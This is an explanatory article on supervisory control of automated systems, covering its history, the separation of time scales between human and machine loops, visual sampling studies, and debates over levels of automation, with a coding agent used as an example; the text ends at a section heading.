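# Supervisory control and the separation of human and machine time scales

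## What is supervisory control?

In supervisory control, a person intermittently instructs, monitors and adjusts a computer that controls a process. The person chooses a temperature, a heading or a destination, and the computer works continuously to reach and hold it. Airline pilots work this way when the autopilot is on, as do the people who run power stations, refineries, undersea vehicles and factory robots. The idea dates from the 1960s, when Ferrell and Sheridan, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed it in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (1967) for mechanical arms that people on Earth would operate in space. Signals would take too long to travel for anyone to steer each movement of such an arm, so the operator would send it goals and a computer at the far end would control the movements.

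The building block of supervisory control is the control loop. A sensor measures some quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the set point), and an actuator, such as a valve, motor or heater, pushes the quantity toward the set point. Then the sensor measures again. In a house with a thermostat, the set point is the number on the dial, and the loop runs through the thermometer, the switch, the furnace and the air in the room. The thermostat "closes" this loop because it acts on what it measures. A person could also close it by reading a thermometer and working the furnace by hand. A toaster on a timer runs open loop because it heats for two minutes without measuring the bread.

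Under supervisory control the machine closes the fast loops, and the person makes slower decisions above them. Robotics engineers treat this as one end of a range. At the other end is direct control, in which the user steers every motion with no automated help. As Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, describes the supervisory end, commands and feedback pass at a very high level and the robot needs a good deal of intelligence of its own. (Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham's theory of discrete-event systems also goes by the name "supervisory control", but it is a different subject, in which the supervisor is an automaton that blocks unwanted events.)

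### Arms at a distance

Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, traces modern remote manipulators to about 1945, when Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratories, developed linked arms that let an operator outside a sealed "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. The first arms used mechanical linkages. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced these, and closed-circuit television replaced the cell window, so the operator could sit any distance away.

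Operating a machine from far enough away introduces a delay. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth who moves an arm there sees the result more than two and a half seconds later. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested whether such a delay would make remote manipulation impossible, as some engineers had supposed, by inserting one between the handle that the operator held and the arm that followed it. Without being told to, most operators adopted the same method, which Ferrell called "move-and-wait": they made a short move without seeing its result, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, corrected, and moved again. The method worked so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with a delay from how people did it without one.

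It was also slow, because every pause lasts at least one round trip of the signal. If the arm is on the Moon, twenty pauses add most of a minute to a job. On Mars, where the round trip takes about six to forty-five minutes, they would add between two and fifteen hours.

In March 1967, at a conference on manual control whose proceedings NASA (1967) published, Sheridan and Ferrell argued explicitly for taking the person out of the fast loop. They said that delay lengthens a task for as long as the person stays in the loop, so the person should instead act as a supervisor, "intermittently setting subgoals" for a remote system of motors, hands and a small computer. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that serves a larger one, such as grasping a block in order to put it in a box.

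Their colleagues at MIT had already built a working version. Rarich and Barber connected a mechanical arm with touch sensors to a minicomputer, and the operator typed commands to it. The simplest command specified a motor, a direction and a speed. A better one told the hand to move left for forty units or until particular touch sensors fired, then to stop if it had gone the full distance and to rotate if it had touched something. The operator decided in advance what the hand should do in either case. With a real delay, the operator would learn which had happened only after the hand had responded.

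At the same conference, Lyman and Freedy proposed a rival scheme in which a manipulator would learn patterns of movement from experience while a person stood by to override the errant ones. Sheridan and Ferrell contrasted the two schemes, describing their own operator as a strategic planner and Lyman and Freedy's as someone who corrected mistakes. In later versions of supervisory control, the operator must both plan and correct mistakes.

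McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested how much supervision helped with a simple task on a computer screen. The operator used two knobs and some switches to steer a pair of jaws, pick up a block and lower it into a hole. For the three fiddly parts (grasping the block, finding the hole, setting the block down), the operator could call an automatic routine, which ran until it finished or the operator switched it off. Under delay, the routines reduced the number of commands the operator had to send but had less effect on completion time. McCandlish concluded that they mainly eased the perceptual burden, that supervising took more training than direct control, and that its advantages appeared when the task was hard to do by hand. The test was limited to one two-dimensional task, so simple that McCandlish could have programmed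 all of it beforehand. McCandlish also made an observation that has held up well, though the paper calls it anecdotal. Operators tended to want a picture while the automatic routines ran, to stay confident that the routines were doing what the operators had intended.

According to Sheridan's history, supervisory control also had advantages when the channel had no delay, in tasks where avoiding a collision or a dropped object required a quicker reaction than the distant operator could manage. Signal delay turned out to be a special case, because human reaction time is also a delay. When a process is fast enough, an operator sitting next to the machine is in much the same position as one on another planet, which is why an idea about mechanical arms in space could also apply to aircraft and power plants.

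### The 1984 definitions

By the early 1980s computers stood between people and machinery in all of these places, and nobody had a settled account of what job remained for the person. In February 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council brought nine researchers to Sarasota, Florida, for two days to discuss how to study it. Most of the vocabulary comes from the workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984). The report places supervisory control in the third wave of human-factors work. The first wave dealt with displays and knobs, the second dealt with the whole control loop, including the human, and the third came with the computer. (In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan (2020) counts similar phases, fifteen years each, from 1940 to 1985.) The participants admitted that "we are neophytes in knowing how to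 design" third-wave systems.

Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in two ways. In the strict sense, one or more people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it intermittently and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors and the task environment. They use "effector" for anything that acts on the world, such as a gripper or a valve. In the broad sense, a computer only has to do complex translation between the person and the process. It may condense many readings into one display, or turn a short command into many detailed actions, even with no immediate feedback.

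Supervisory control in the strict sense, unlike the broad sense, requires the computer to act on new information with only blanket authorization from the person. Suppose an operator tells a robot arm to move its hand ten centimeters to the left, and a computer works out the rotation of each joint and sends the signals. If nothing measures where the hand ends up, the arrangement is supervisory only in the broad sense. If the computer checks the hand's position and corrects it, the arrangement is supervisory in the strict sense. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the person may be unable to tell which of the two is happening, since everything the person sees and does passes through the computer. The strict sense is the one that matters for dividing work between slow people and fast machines, because an open-loop machine cannot correct its own errors, so somebody has to catch them at the machine's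 pace or accept them.

The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directives, and the staff interpret them and turn them into detailed actions. The staff also gather detailed results and summarize them for the manager. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved. The analogy describes the job well but is a poor basis for calculation. Sheridan, in *Automation*, compares modeling an operator's relation to automation with modeling "management", and doubts that a single model makes sense at that level of generality.

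The smallest example in the workshop report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. A few relays can serve as the computer in this case. Larger systems have at least two levels of computer. The human-interactive subsystem takes the person's commands, assembles displays and may give advice. The task-interactive subsystem closes the control loop around the process. Sheridan and Ferrell had drawn the same pair in 1967, with one computer on each side of a "barrier" of time, space or noise. In a modern plant, the human-interactive subsystem would be the control-room system, and the task-interactive subsystem would be the small controller on a particular pump or valve. One control-room system can serve many such controllers, an arrangement that Sheridan and Hennessy call a proven principle of organization in both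 physical and biological systems.

Activity in one layer is only loosely coupled to activity in another, so a supervisor normally sees little of what happens in the layers below. This separation is efficient while everything works, but it makes the system's state very hard to determine when something breaks.

According to Sheridan and Hennessy, an operator's behavior depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real reliability. Operators who doubt that a lower-level controller will carry out a command spend time checking it, and beyond some point they prefer to do the task themselves. McCandlish's operators, who wanted to see the automatic routines at work, showed a mild form of this distrust. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study by Wood in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm despite plain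 evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

### Five functions and three loops

Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. In a hypothetical example of how these fit together, an operator at a chemical plant looks after a steam-heated reactor. A controller reads the thermometer every second and moves the steam valve to hold a set point of 80 °C. The next scheduled product needs 85 °C.

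The operator first plans, which in the 1984 scheme includes setting subgoals under the goal that the job supplies. She decides to bring the reactor to 83 °C, hold it there for twenty minutes and then go on to 85 °C. She also plans to cut the steam if it reaches 88 °C. Next she instructs the computer by entering the new set point, a limit on how fast the temperature may rise and an alarm at 88 °C. From then on the controller works the valve.

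Monitoring takes up most of the shift. She watches the temperature climb and level off. A laboratory sample suggests that the batch is slightly too hot, so she lowers the set point to 84.5 and leaves the controller running.

An hour later the temperature passes 86 and keeps rising, although the controller is calling for less steam. Now she has to break into the automatic loop and intervene, by switching the controller to manual and shutting a second valve upstream. To do that sensibly, she first needs some idea of what is wrong. The steam valve may have stuck, the thermometer may be faulty, or the reaction may be producing its own heat, and shutting off steam fixes only the first problem. Sheridan's essay on automation lists diagnosing as a separate function between monitoring and intervening, for a total of six. The longer list seems better for emergencies, where diagnosis can take up most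 of the available time.

The valve had stuck. Once the maintenance crew has freed it, she instructs the controller again and the batch resumes. Learning feeds back into planning some weeks later, when she and her colleagues notice that the valve sticks after long periods in one position and add a valve check to the plan for the next product change.

Three nested loops connect these functions, each with a different feedback delay. The shortest is within monitoring, where the operator looks, adjusts and looks again. An intermediate loop runs from intervening back to instructing, as when the operator stopped the controller and later restarted it. The longest runs from learning back to planning. Sheridan and Hennessy rank the delays as short, intermediate and long but give no times. In the reactor they might be minutes, an hour or two, and weeks.

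Changing a set point can involve planning and instructing as well as monitoring, even when the keystrokes are the same. Sheridan and Hennessy count the adjustment of set points as part of monitoring, inside the shortest loop, because automatic control continues throughout. The trim from 85 to 84.5 fits that description. The move from 80 to 85 also involved planning and instructing, because it was made for a new product and had subgoals and a stopping rule.

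All three of these loops pass through the person. The controller's own loop runs beneath them once a second, and no human enters it unless something goes wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy use "inner loop" for the short human cycle of watching and adjusting. Control engineers more often use it for the machine's fast cycle, which carries out an instruction, and call the slower cycle that chooses and changes instructions the outer loop. In that usage, the reactor's controller is the inner loop and the operator is the outer one. The arrangement works because the controller has usually settled before she acts again.

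People and computers can divide the five functions in different ways. In the nuclear plants of 1984, automatic systems started the emergency response to extreme faults, while operators handled the follow-up and managed milder faults entirely by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy report that, at the time, a human supervisor was believed to be far better than any computer at finding the best course in nonroutine circumstances in most complex processes, partly because nobody could write down the criteria as equations. They conclude more firmly that a supervisory control system can never be completely closed, since the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals.

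An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by planning and using tools. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent searches the files, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, often with no further instruction. This meets the strict 1984 definition, since a person supplies a goal and an occasional correction while a computer closes the loop through its environment. But the agent also chooses and revises subgoals, which the operator did at the reactor.

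## Why can a slow person govern a fast machine?

The reactor and its operator are an example of time-scale separation, in which a fast process settles between the moves of a slower one, so the slower one can treat it as already settled. A person who changes a set point every few minutes therefore does not need to know what the valve did in between. How well this works depends on how much faster the inner loop is than the operator.

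### How much error is left

Let r be the set point and x the temperature, and suppose the controller closes the gap between them at a rate proportional to its size:

ε·dx/dt = −(x − r)

The constant ε (epsilon), called the time constant, is a length of time, and it is short for a fast loop. After the set point changes, the gap shrinks as e^(−t/ε), so 37% of it is left after one time constant and less than 1% after five.

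Suppose the supervisor acts every 60 seconds. If ε is 1 second, sixty time constants pass between her actions, and the remaining gap is about 10⁻²⁶ of the original, far too small for a thermometer to detect. She can treat the temperature as equal to her setting. If ε is 60 seconds, 37% of the gap remains when she next acts.

That leftover gap can mislead her. Suppose she wants to raise the temperature from 80 °C to 85 °C, and each time she looks, she corrects the set point by the error she sees. With the slow loop, the first reading is 83.2. She thinks this is the final result and raises the set point by 1.8 degrees, to 86.8. A minute later the temperature is 85.5, so she starts to lower the set point, but after another minute the temperature has reached 86.0. If she had left the set point at 85, the temperature would have risen to 85 and stopped. In a loop this simple the swings die away,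 but they can grow in a loop with an extra delay, such as when someone adjusts a shower at the end of a long pipe.

When a process is slow to respond, the supervisor has to act even more slowly, and Ferrell's operators had found a practical way to do this with their move-and-wait method.

### Loops inside loops

Engineers face the same problem when both loops are automatic. In cascade control, an outer controller supplies the set point for an inner one. In the pulp dryer described in *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026), an outer loop regulates airflow and an inner loop, designed to be at least five times faster, regulates fan speed. *Five Rules*, a handout for engineering students, offers this factor as a way to keep loops from "fighting among themselves". *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control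 Architectures* (2024) also gives a factor of five, while *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives a range of three to ten.

The equation above suggests why the numbers fall there. After one time constant of the outer loop, an inner loop three times faster has 5% of its gap left to close. The remainder is 0.7% at five times faster and under 0.01% at ten times, so more speed adds little.

In some machines, the separation comes from the physics. *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022) points out that the current in a motor's coils changes much faster than the speed of its heavy rotor. A current loop therefore fits naturally inside a speed loop. In other machines, the engineer has to create the separation by tuning the controllers. When the outer loop is a person, human slowness provides most of the separation. By the fivefold rule, someone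 who acts once a minute can safely supervise any loop with a time constant of about 12 seconds or less. With a large furnace that takes hours to respond, the operator is faster than the machine and must learn to wait.

The inner loop also deals with disturbances. If something slows the dryer's fan, the speed controller corrects the speed before the airflow has changed much, so the disturbance hardly affects the outer controller or the person in its place.

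Singular perturbation theory makes the argument general. Let z stand for the slow quantities and x for the fast ones:

dz/dt = g(z, x)
ε·dx/dt = f(z, x)

The first step is to set ε to zero, which treats the fast part as infinitely fast. The second line then becomes an algebraic equation, 0 = f(z, x), whose solution gives x as a function of z, x = h(z). This is the quasi-steady state, the value at which the fast part would settle if z were held constant. Substituting it into the first line gives dz/dt = g(z, h(z)), a model with only the slow quantities. In the reactor, x = h(z) means that the temperature equals the set point, which is what the operator assumes.

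The second step is to check the assumption that x settles at h(z), measuring time in units of ε so that z barely moves. If x settles reliably for every relevant value of z, and the slow model is also stable, then the whole system is stable as long as ε is small enough. The theorem gives no universal figure for "small enough", so practicing engineers rely on rules of thumb such as the factor of five.

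This mathematics requires a gap in speed between the levels, but the higher level does not have to be the slower one. In the electrical networks of *Stability of DC Microgrids with Nested Nonlinear Control Frameworks* (2025), the outer loop works through fast communication links, and the analysis assumes that it is faster than everything beneath it. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) describes a way to stabilize systems without a gap, by giving the fast loop an extra signal that accounts for how its resting point shifts as the slow quantities move. Designers of automatic cascades usually know that relationship in advance. It would be much harder to supply for a human supervisor, because nobody can write the supervisor's next decision as a formula, so human supervisors depend on the gap.

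### How often must the supervisor look?

A settled inner loop lets the operator go a long time between actions, but she still has to notice when something slow goes wrong. The sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon made famous in the 1940s, gives a first estimate of how often she needs to look. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, an observer can reconstruct all of it from 2W readings per second. An operator who looks once a minute can therefore follow a quantity whose fastest cycle takes two minutes or more.

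The inner loop also removes quick fluctuations, which lowers the bandwidth W of the signal the person watches, so she can look less often without missing anything. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, suggests that design has evolved around this limit. Most processes under human supervision run slowly, and designers automate the control of fast ones.

In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) carefully tested whether people look at instruments as the theorem prescribes. Five high-school students each watched six dials with wandering pointers and pressed a switch whenever a pointer went past a limit. The pointers' bandwidths ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second, chosen to fill the students' time almost completely. A look at a dial takes about 0.4 seconds, which allows 2.5 looks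 a second, and the six dials together required 2.4. After the students had had ten hours of practice, a camera filmed their eyes.

The students looked more often at the faster dials, but the increase was smaller than the two extra looks a second that the theorem predicts for each extra cycle per second of bandwidth. The raw figure was about 0.6, which rose to 1.34 after a correction for repeated looks at the same dial, which the film could not separate. The students looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as they needed to, and at the fastest somewhat too rarely. An earlier experiment with four dials, none as slow as the slowest one here, had produced a slope of 2.4.

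Senders and colleagues offer forgetting as one explanation. In theory, the slowest dial needed a look only about every 17 seconds, but by then a student who had read five other dials might have forgotten what it showed. So memory, as well as the speed of the process, limits how long a supervisor can go without looking.

They also saw that the sampling theorem is about reconstructing a signal, whereas most operators only want to know whether the signal is still within limits. An operator can wait to recheck a pointer resting far from its limit but needs to look again soon at one close to it, whatever its average speed. In the 1960s nobody could record eye movements and pointer positions together to test whether people behaved this way.

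In *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the 1966 experiment with 86 university students and the same six bandwidths. The overall pattern was almost the same. But the students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they also looked more at fast-moving pointers. They caught only about half of the threshold crossings, even with a half-second margin either way. They had practiced for minutes, while the 1966 students had practiced for hours, so the figure probably understates what trained operators could do. Even so, people can miss many events when their workload is, in theory, just manageable.

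The follow-up *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) raises doubts about how much of this behavior is a learned schedule. In half the trials, the screen showed only a small circle around the point where the person was looking, so the 33 participants could not see the other dials move. In those trials, the slope between bandwidth and looking fell from 0.47 to 0.095, and the share of crossings that participants caught fell from 47% to 31%. Much of their apparent skill in choosing where to look next seems to have come from noticing movement at the edge of vision, though long practice might change that. The finding matters for control rooms where operators call up one variable at a time, because they cannot notice a change in a variable that is not on the screen. Moray had already proposed that the computer log which variables the operator had examined and prompt the operator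 about any that had gone unread for long.

### When a look has a price

A supervisor who takes a reading also gives up at least the chance to look elsewhere. Sheridan built this into a theory of supervisory sampling in 1970. A reading is most valuable when it is fresh and loses value as the process changes. As Moray states the rule, the supervisor should choose the interval T that maximizes V(T) − C/T, where V(T) is the value a reading still has after time T and C is the cost of taking one. Shorter intervals increase C/T, while longer ones leave the supervisor acting on stale information.

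Suppose that a reading loses its value exponentially with a time constant of ten minutes, and that each look carries a penalty equal to the value of one minute of perfectly fresh information. The best interval between looks is then a little under four minutes. If the penalty doubles, the best interval grows to about six minutes. With several instruments, Moray adds to the penalty for each look the probability that another instrument will need attention at the same moment.

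People consistently fall short of this ideal by sampling too often. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal and considered both their errors and the cost of their samples. The participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when these were the best choice. The students who looked too often at the slowest dial had erred in the same direction.

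People tend to check slow variables too often, but they may stop checking the ones that matter only in a rare emergency. During the 1966 experiment, the fastest dial was dead for one student's entire recording, and nobody noticed until the end. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second, and not once in the tenth. She was right to stop, since the dial had nothing to show. But an operator whose alarm gauge has stayed still for three years also learns not to look at it, and Moray warns that operators can stop scanning such instruments altogether.

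### Two working hierarchies

Real systems often stack more than two loops. An electricity grid must match generation to consumption from moment to moment, and its frequency shows how well it is doing. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the frequency drops. In continental Europe, where the target is 50 cycles per second (50 Hz), the response comes in layers:

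- At once, the spinning generators give up some of their stored energy, which slows the fall. This is physics, with no controller involved.
- Within 30 seconds, governors at individual power stations raise output in proportion to the drop. They stop the fall but leave the frequency a little below 50 Hz, because they supply extra power only while there is a shortfall.
- Within about five minutes, a central computer restores 50 Hz by sending new set points to selected power stations every few seconds. As the frequency recovers, the governors return to their resting position.
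- Within about twelve and a half minutes, reserves that control-room staff call up by hand can take over from the automatic ones, which are then free for the next failure.

Schedules for the next quarter-hours and the next day come above these. The step from 30 seconds to five minutes is tenfold, but the step from the computer to the staff is only two and a half times, which seems too small for the fivefold rule. The computer and the staff are less likely to interfere with each other than that ratio suggests, because these times are deadlines for delivering full power, not time constants, and the staff make occasional decisions instead of running a continuous loop.

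James Albus, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made the stretching of time a design principle for robots. In the version of the architecture for the US Army's experimental driverless vehicles, around 2000, each level plans about ten times further ahead than the level below:

| Level | What it plans | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Servo | Output of individual motors | 0.05 seconds |
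| Primitive | Steering and speed | 0.5 seconds |
| Subsystem | A path clear of obstacles | 5 seconds |
| Vehicle | Movement among nearby objects | 50 seconds |
| Section | Work of a small group of vehicles | 10 minutes |
| Platoon | Work of several groups | 2 hours |
| Battalion | The day's mission | 24 hours |

The planning horizon shrinks by a factor of about 1.7 million from the top level to the bottom, in six steps that each divide it by ten or twelve. The first step of a plan at one level becomes the goal of the level below, which works out the details on a finer scale. The battalion plan leaves out steering, which is handled at a level that has no information about the mission. A person could enter commands at any level but would be too slow to keep up at the lowest two.

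Every level in this design planned, so machines were setting subgoals for other machines long before current AI agents. But each level took its goal from the level above, and a person could read and change the goals at the top on a scale of minutes to hours.

### Conditions for a slow supervisor

The preceding analysis implies four conditions for a slow person in charge of a fast machine. The list does not come from any single source.

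1. The inner loop is stable. With the sign in the first equation reversed, the gap would grow as e^(t/ε). At an ε of 1 second, a one-degree error would pass 20,000 degrees in ten seconds on paper, and in practice the valve would slam to its limit. Speed helps the supervisor only if the loop converges.

2. The goal stays fixed between interventions. A fast loop follows a drifting set point as faithfully as a correct one. If the set point creeps up by one degree a minute and ε is 1 second, the temperature trails it by a sixtieth of a degree, so the controller reports almost no error while the reactor heads for the wrong temperature. The supervisor has to check the set point as well as the gap (a harder job when the machine can revise its own goals).

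3. A few slow summary variables are enough to judge the state of the whole. Moray notes that the displays and controls in a large power station may run into the thousands. At 0.4 seconds a look, one pass over a thousand displays takes nearly seven minutes, even if the operator never stops to think. Grid operators are lucky to have frequency, a single number that reflects the balance of the entire network. But the frequency can sit at 50 Hz while one transmission line overheats, so they have to watch the flows on the lines too.

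4. Automatic systems handle the emergencies that are too fast for the supervisor. If the frequency in continental Europe falls to 49 Hz, relays start to disconnect customers without waiting for anyone's approval. Such systems act on their own reading of the situation, which may be wrong. According to Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, the Patriot air-defense system successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. It also made an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the second war, because of errors in classifying what the radar had tracked.

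## What do levels of automation say about who acts when?

The crew of a Patriot battery can choose semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to order each launch, or automatic mode, in which the system fires without an order while the operator watches. A level of automation is a position on a scale that ranks such modes by how much of a task the machine does instead of the person.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale while reviewing ways to control underwater vehicles, with their arms and sensors, from a distance. Sheridan reworded it in 1992. In that version, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, the ten levels are roughly these:

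1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists the possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
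9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer does everything and ignores the person.

### Approval, veto and report

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the person's choice. From level 5 upward, the levels differ mostly in timing. At level 5, the machine does nothing until the operator approves the action. At level 6, it acts when a time limit runs out unless the operator objects. At level 7, it acts first and then informs the operator, who can at most repair the results.

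Suppose a machine can propose an action every 10 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to judge one. At level 5, the machine has to slow down to the person's pace of at most 120 actions an hour. At level 6, with a 30-second veto period, the machine can continue at 360 an hour, but the person can judge only one proposal in three, and the rest go ahead unexamined. At level 7, all 360 go ahead, and each hour of the machine's work gives the person three hours of reading. The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks on the list because the machine no longer waits for the person.

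The scale doesn't specify how long the veto period at level 6 lasts. In the 1978 wording, the computer told the person in plenty of time to stop the action. By 1992 the wording had changed to a "restricted" time. A half-second veto period fits the later wording, but in practice it is hardly different from level 7. A week-long one would probably give the person more control than a hurried approval at level 5, so the order of the levels doesn't reliably show how much control the person has.

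### Splitting the task

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out in 2000 that the ten levels mainly describe deciding and acting, while a machine can also take over the work that comes before. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. A hospital monitor that measures a patient's heart rate and works out the trend but leaves treatment to a nurse is high on the first two stages and low on the others, while an airbag is high on all four.

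Designers can automate one stage heavily and another lightly. For future air-traffic control, Parasuraman and his coauthors recommended a high level of automation for gathering and analyzing information. For high-risk decisions, they recommended that the computer only suggest an action to the controller.

Mica Endsley and David Kaber had divided the work differently a year earlier, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Their four functions are monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, and arranged ten of the 81 possible combinations as a single scale. In "batch processing", for example, the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer implements it. At the ninth level, "supervisory control", the computer does all three while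 the person monitors and steps in if necessary. Sheridan uses the term more broadly, to include cases where the person does much of the planning.

Endsley and Kaber had thirty people perform a simulated control task at various levels. When the person and the computer generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. A middle level can evidently be worse than the levels on both sides of it, so moving up or down the scale by one does not have a predictable effect. (They also tested how well people recovered when the automation failed, a matter with a large literature of its own.)

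### One coding agent, several levels

Consider a coding agent that a programmer has asked to fix a bug. It may read and edit files in one folder freely. For any command that is not on an approved list, it shows a permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve one action before it runs. On the Sheridan–Verplank scale, the parts of its job fall at different levels:

| Part of the job | What the agent does | Level |
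|---|---|---|
| Releasing the fix to customers | Recommends it and leaves it to the programmer | 4 |
| Running an unlisted command | Waits for approval | 5 |
| Editing a file | Makes the change, then shows it | 7 |
| Reading a file | Reads it and records this in a log | 8 |
| Summarizing the work | Omits the steps it judges minor | 9 |

The agent has no single level, because its most frequent actions are at level 7 or 8 and its most consequential one is at level 4. Even the levels assigned to individual actions are debatable. If the agent displays each edit for a second before saving it, and the programmer can press a key to stop it, the edit is formally at level 6, although most people could not react in time. The level also depends on what counts as one action. If the programmer looks at nothing until the whole fix is finished and then accepts or rejects it, the fix as a whole is at level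 5, even though every step in it ran at level 7 or above.

The four-stage model handles some of this better. The agent's level of automation is high for acquiring information, since it chooses which files to open, and for analysis, since it works out the cause of the bug. It is also high for deciding on and making edits, but lower for deciding on unlisted commands. The stages overlap when the agent runs a test, because the test is both a way to acquire information and an action. Unlike reading a thermometer in a reactor, running a badly written test can have side effects, such as overwriting a database.

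On Endsley and Kaber's scale, the agent works at level 9 between prompts. When a prompt appears, the agent has generated an option and the programmer decides whether to select it. This is closest to level 7, "rigid system", where the person must choose from what the computer offers. If the programmer types a different command instead, both have generated options, which looks more like level 5, "decision support". The level therefore changes with the programmer's reply, even though the agent's design stays the same.

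### Can a level predict performance?

These ambiguities are harder to tolerate because a system's level may not predict how well people will perform with it. Kaber himself raised this doubt in the article that opened a 2018 journal issue on models of human–automation interaction. Individual experiments had produced conflicting results, and Kaber wanted more detailed levels, backed by evidence of how people respond to each.

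Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not help. In their twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, such models had shown little ability to predict performance. They accepted that levels might support useful predictions about simple work, but objected to extending those predictions to flight decks and nuclear control rooms.

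Much of the case for prediction rests on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who combined 18 experiments and found that more automation tends to help in routine conditions and to hurt when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning noticed that only four of the 18 had participants who were not students. They compared those four with their own experiment on licensed nuclear operators, using the rank correlation between the degree of automation and various outcomes. This correlation ranges from −1, when an outcome always falls as automation increases, to 1, when it always rises.

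For routine performance, the correlation was 1 among airline pilots, −0.82 among military personnel working outside their specialty, and zero in the other three experiments. The theory also predicts that people will lose track of the situation as automation increases. The correlation was zero in three of the four experiments that measured this, and 1 in the nuclear simulator, the opposite of the prediction.

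This is a poor basis for prediction, but it is only weak evidence that the predictions are false. The method ranks outcomes by statistical significance, so a zero may just mean that a study was too small to detect a difference, which is common when the participants are scarce experts. Only one of the five experiments has a figure for performance after the automation failed, where the theory's warning is strongest. Jamieson and Skraaning establish that nobody had shown that the predictions hold in complex work. That seems to be enough reason not to rely on the model in safety-critical design, since the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use it.

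They also cite evidence from people who had tried to use levels. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines wrote policies that defined cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy, then found that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer in different combinations, and the airlines revised their policies to allow this. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said a technical group had spent five or six meetings on the Sheridan–Verplank and Endsley–Kaber scales. Chapman asked whether anyone present found the idea useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes.

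The US military had similar trouble. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force advising the Secretary of Defense concluded that levels of autonomy were not much help in design and recommended that the Pentagon drop them. The task force objected that levels direct attention to the computer, when the results depend on how the computer and its operator work together, and that a system can be at several levels at once and can change during a mission, as the coding agent does during a bug fix. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) gives the Board's definition of autonomy, under which an action is automatic or "self-governing" within set boundaries. This definition applies to an action, whereas a level usually describes a whole machine. The Board proposed looking instead at the scope of control each person in the chain of command has, how the division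 of work changes over a mission, and the trade-offs in the design.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a level specifies who does a task but not what the human and the machine need from each other. A programmer who types none of the code still needs to be able to see what the agent is attempting, anticipate what it will do next and redirect it. In their method, coactive design, designers work out these dependencies before considering what to automate. On this view, two agents at the same level can perform very differently if one accepts a correction halfway through a job and the other has to start again.

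Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber defends levels as useful and says designers have nothing better. They reply that a model that predicts poorly is not very useful, and that researchers can reject a theory before they have a replacement. Wickens (2017) is more hopeful about repairing the model, and argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that some simplifications and elaborations would address some of Kaber's concerns.

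In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) reviewed the critics' papers and kept levels as one tool among several. A designer would start with the original levels to identify feasible ways of dividing the work and make a first prediction of the results. More detailed levels would follow in detailed design, alongside Johnson's method and others that continue through testing. This is a reasonable use for a rough vocabulary, and it concedes much of what the critics wanted. It leaves open whether the more detailed levels will predict any better in complex work, which is the point on which Kaber disagrees with Jamieson and Skraaning.

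### Ranking agents by the user's role

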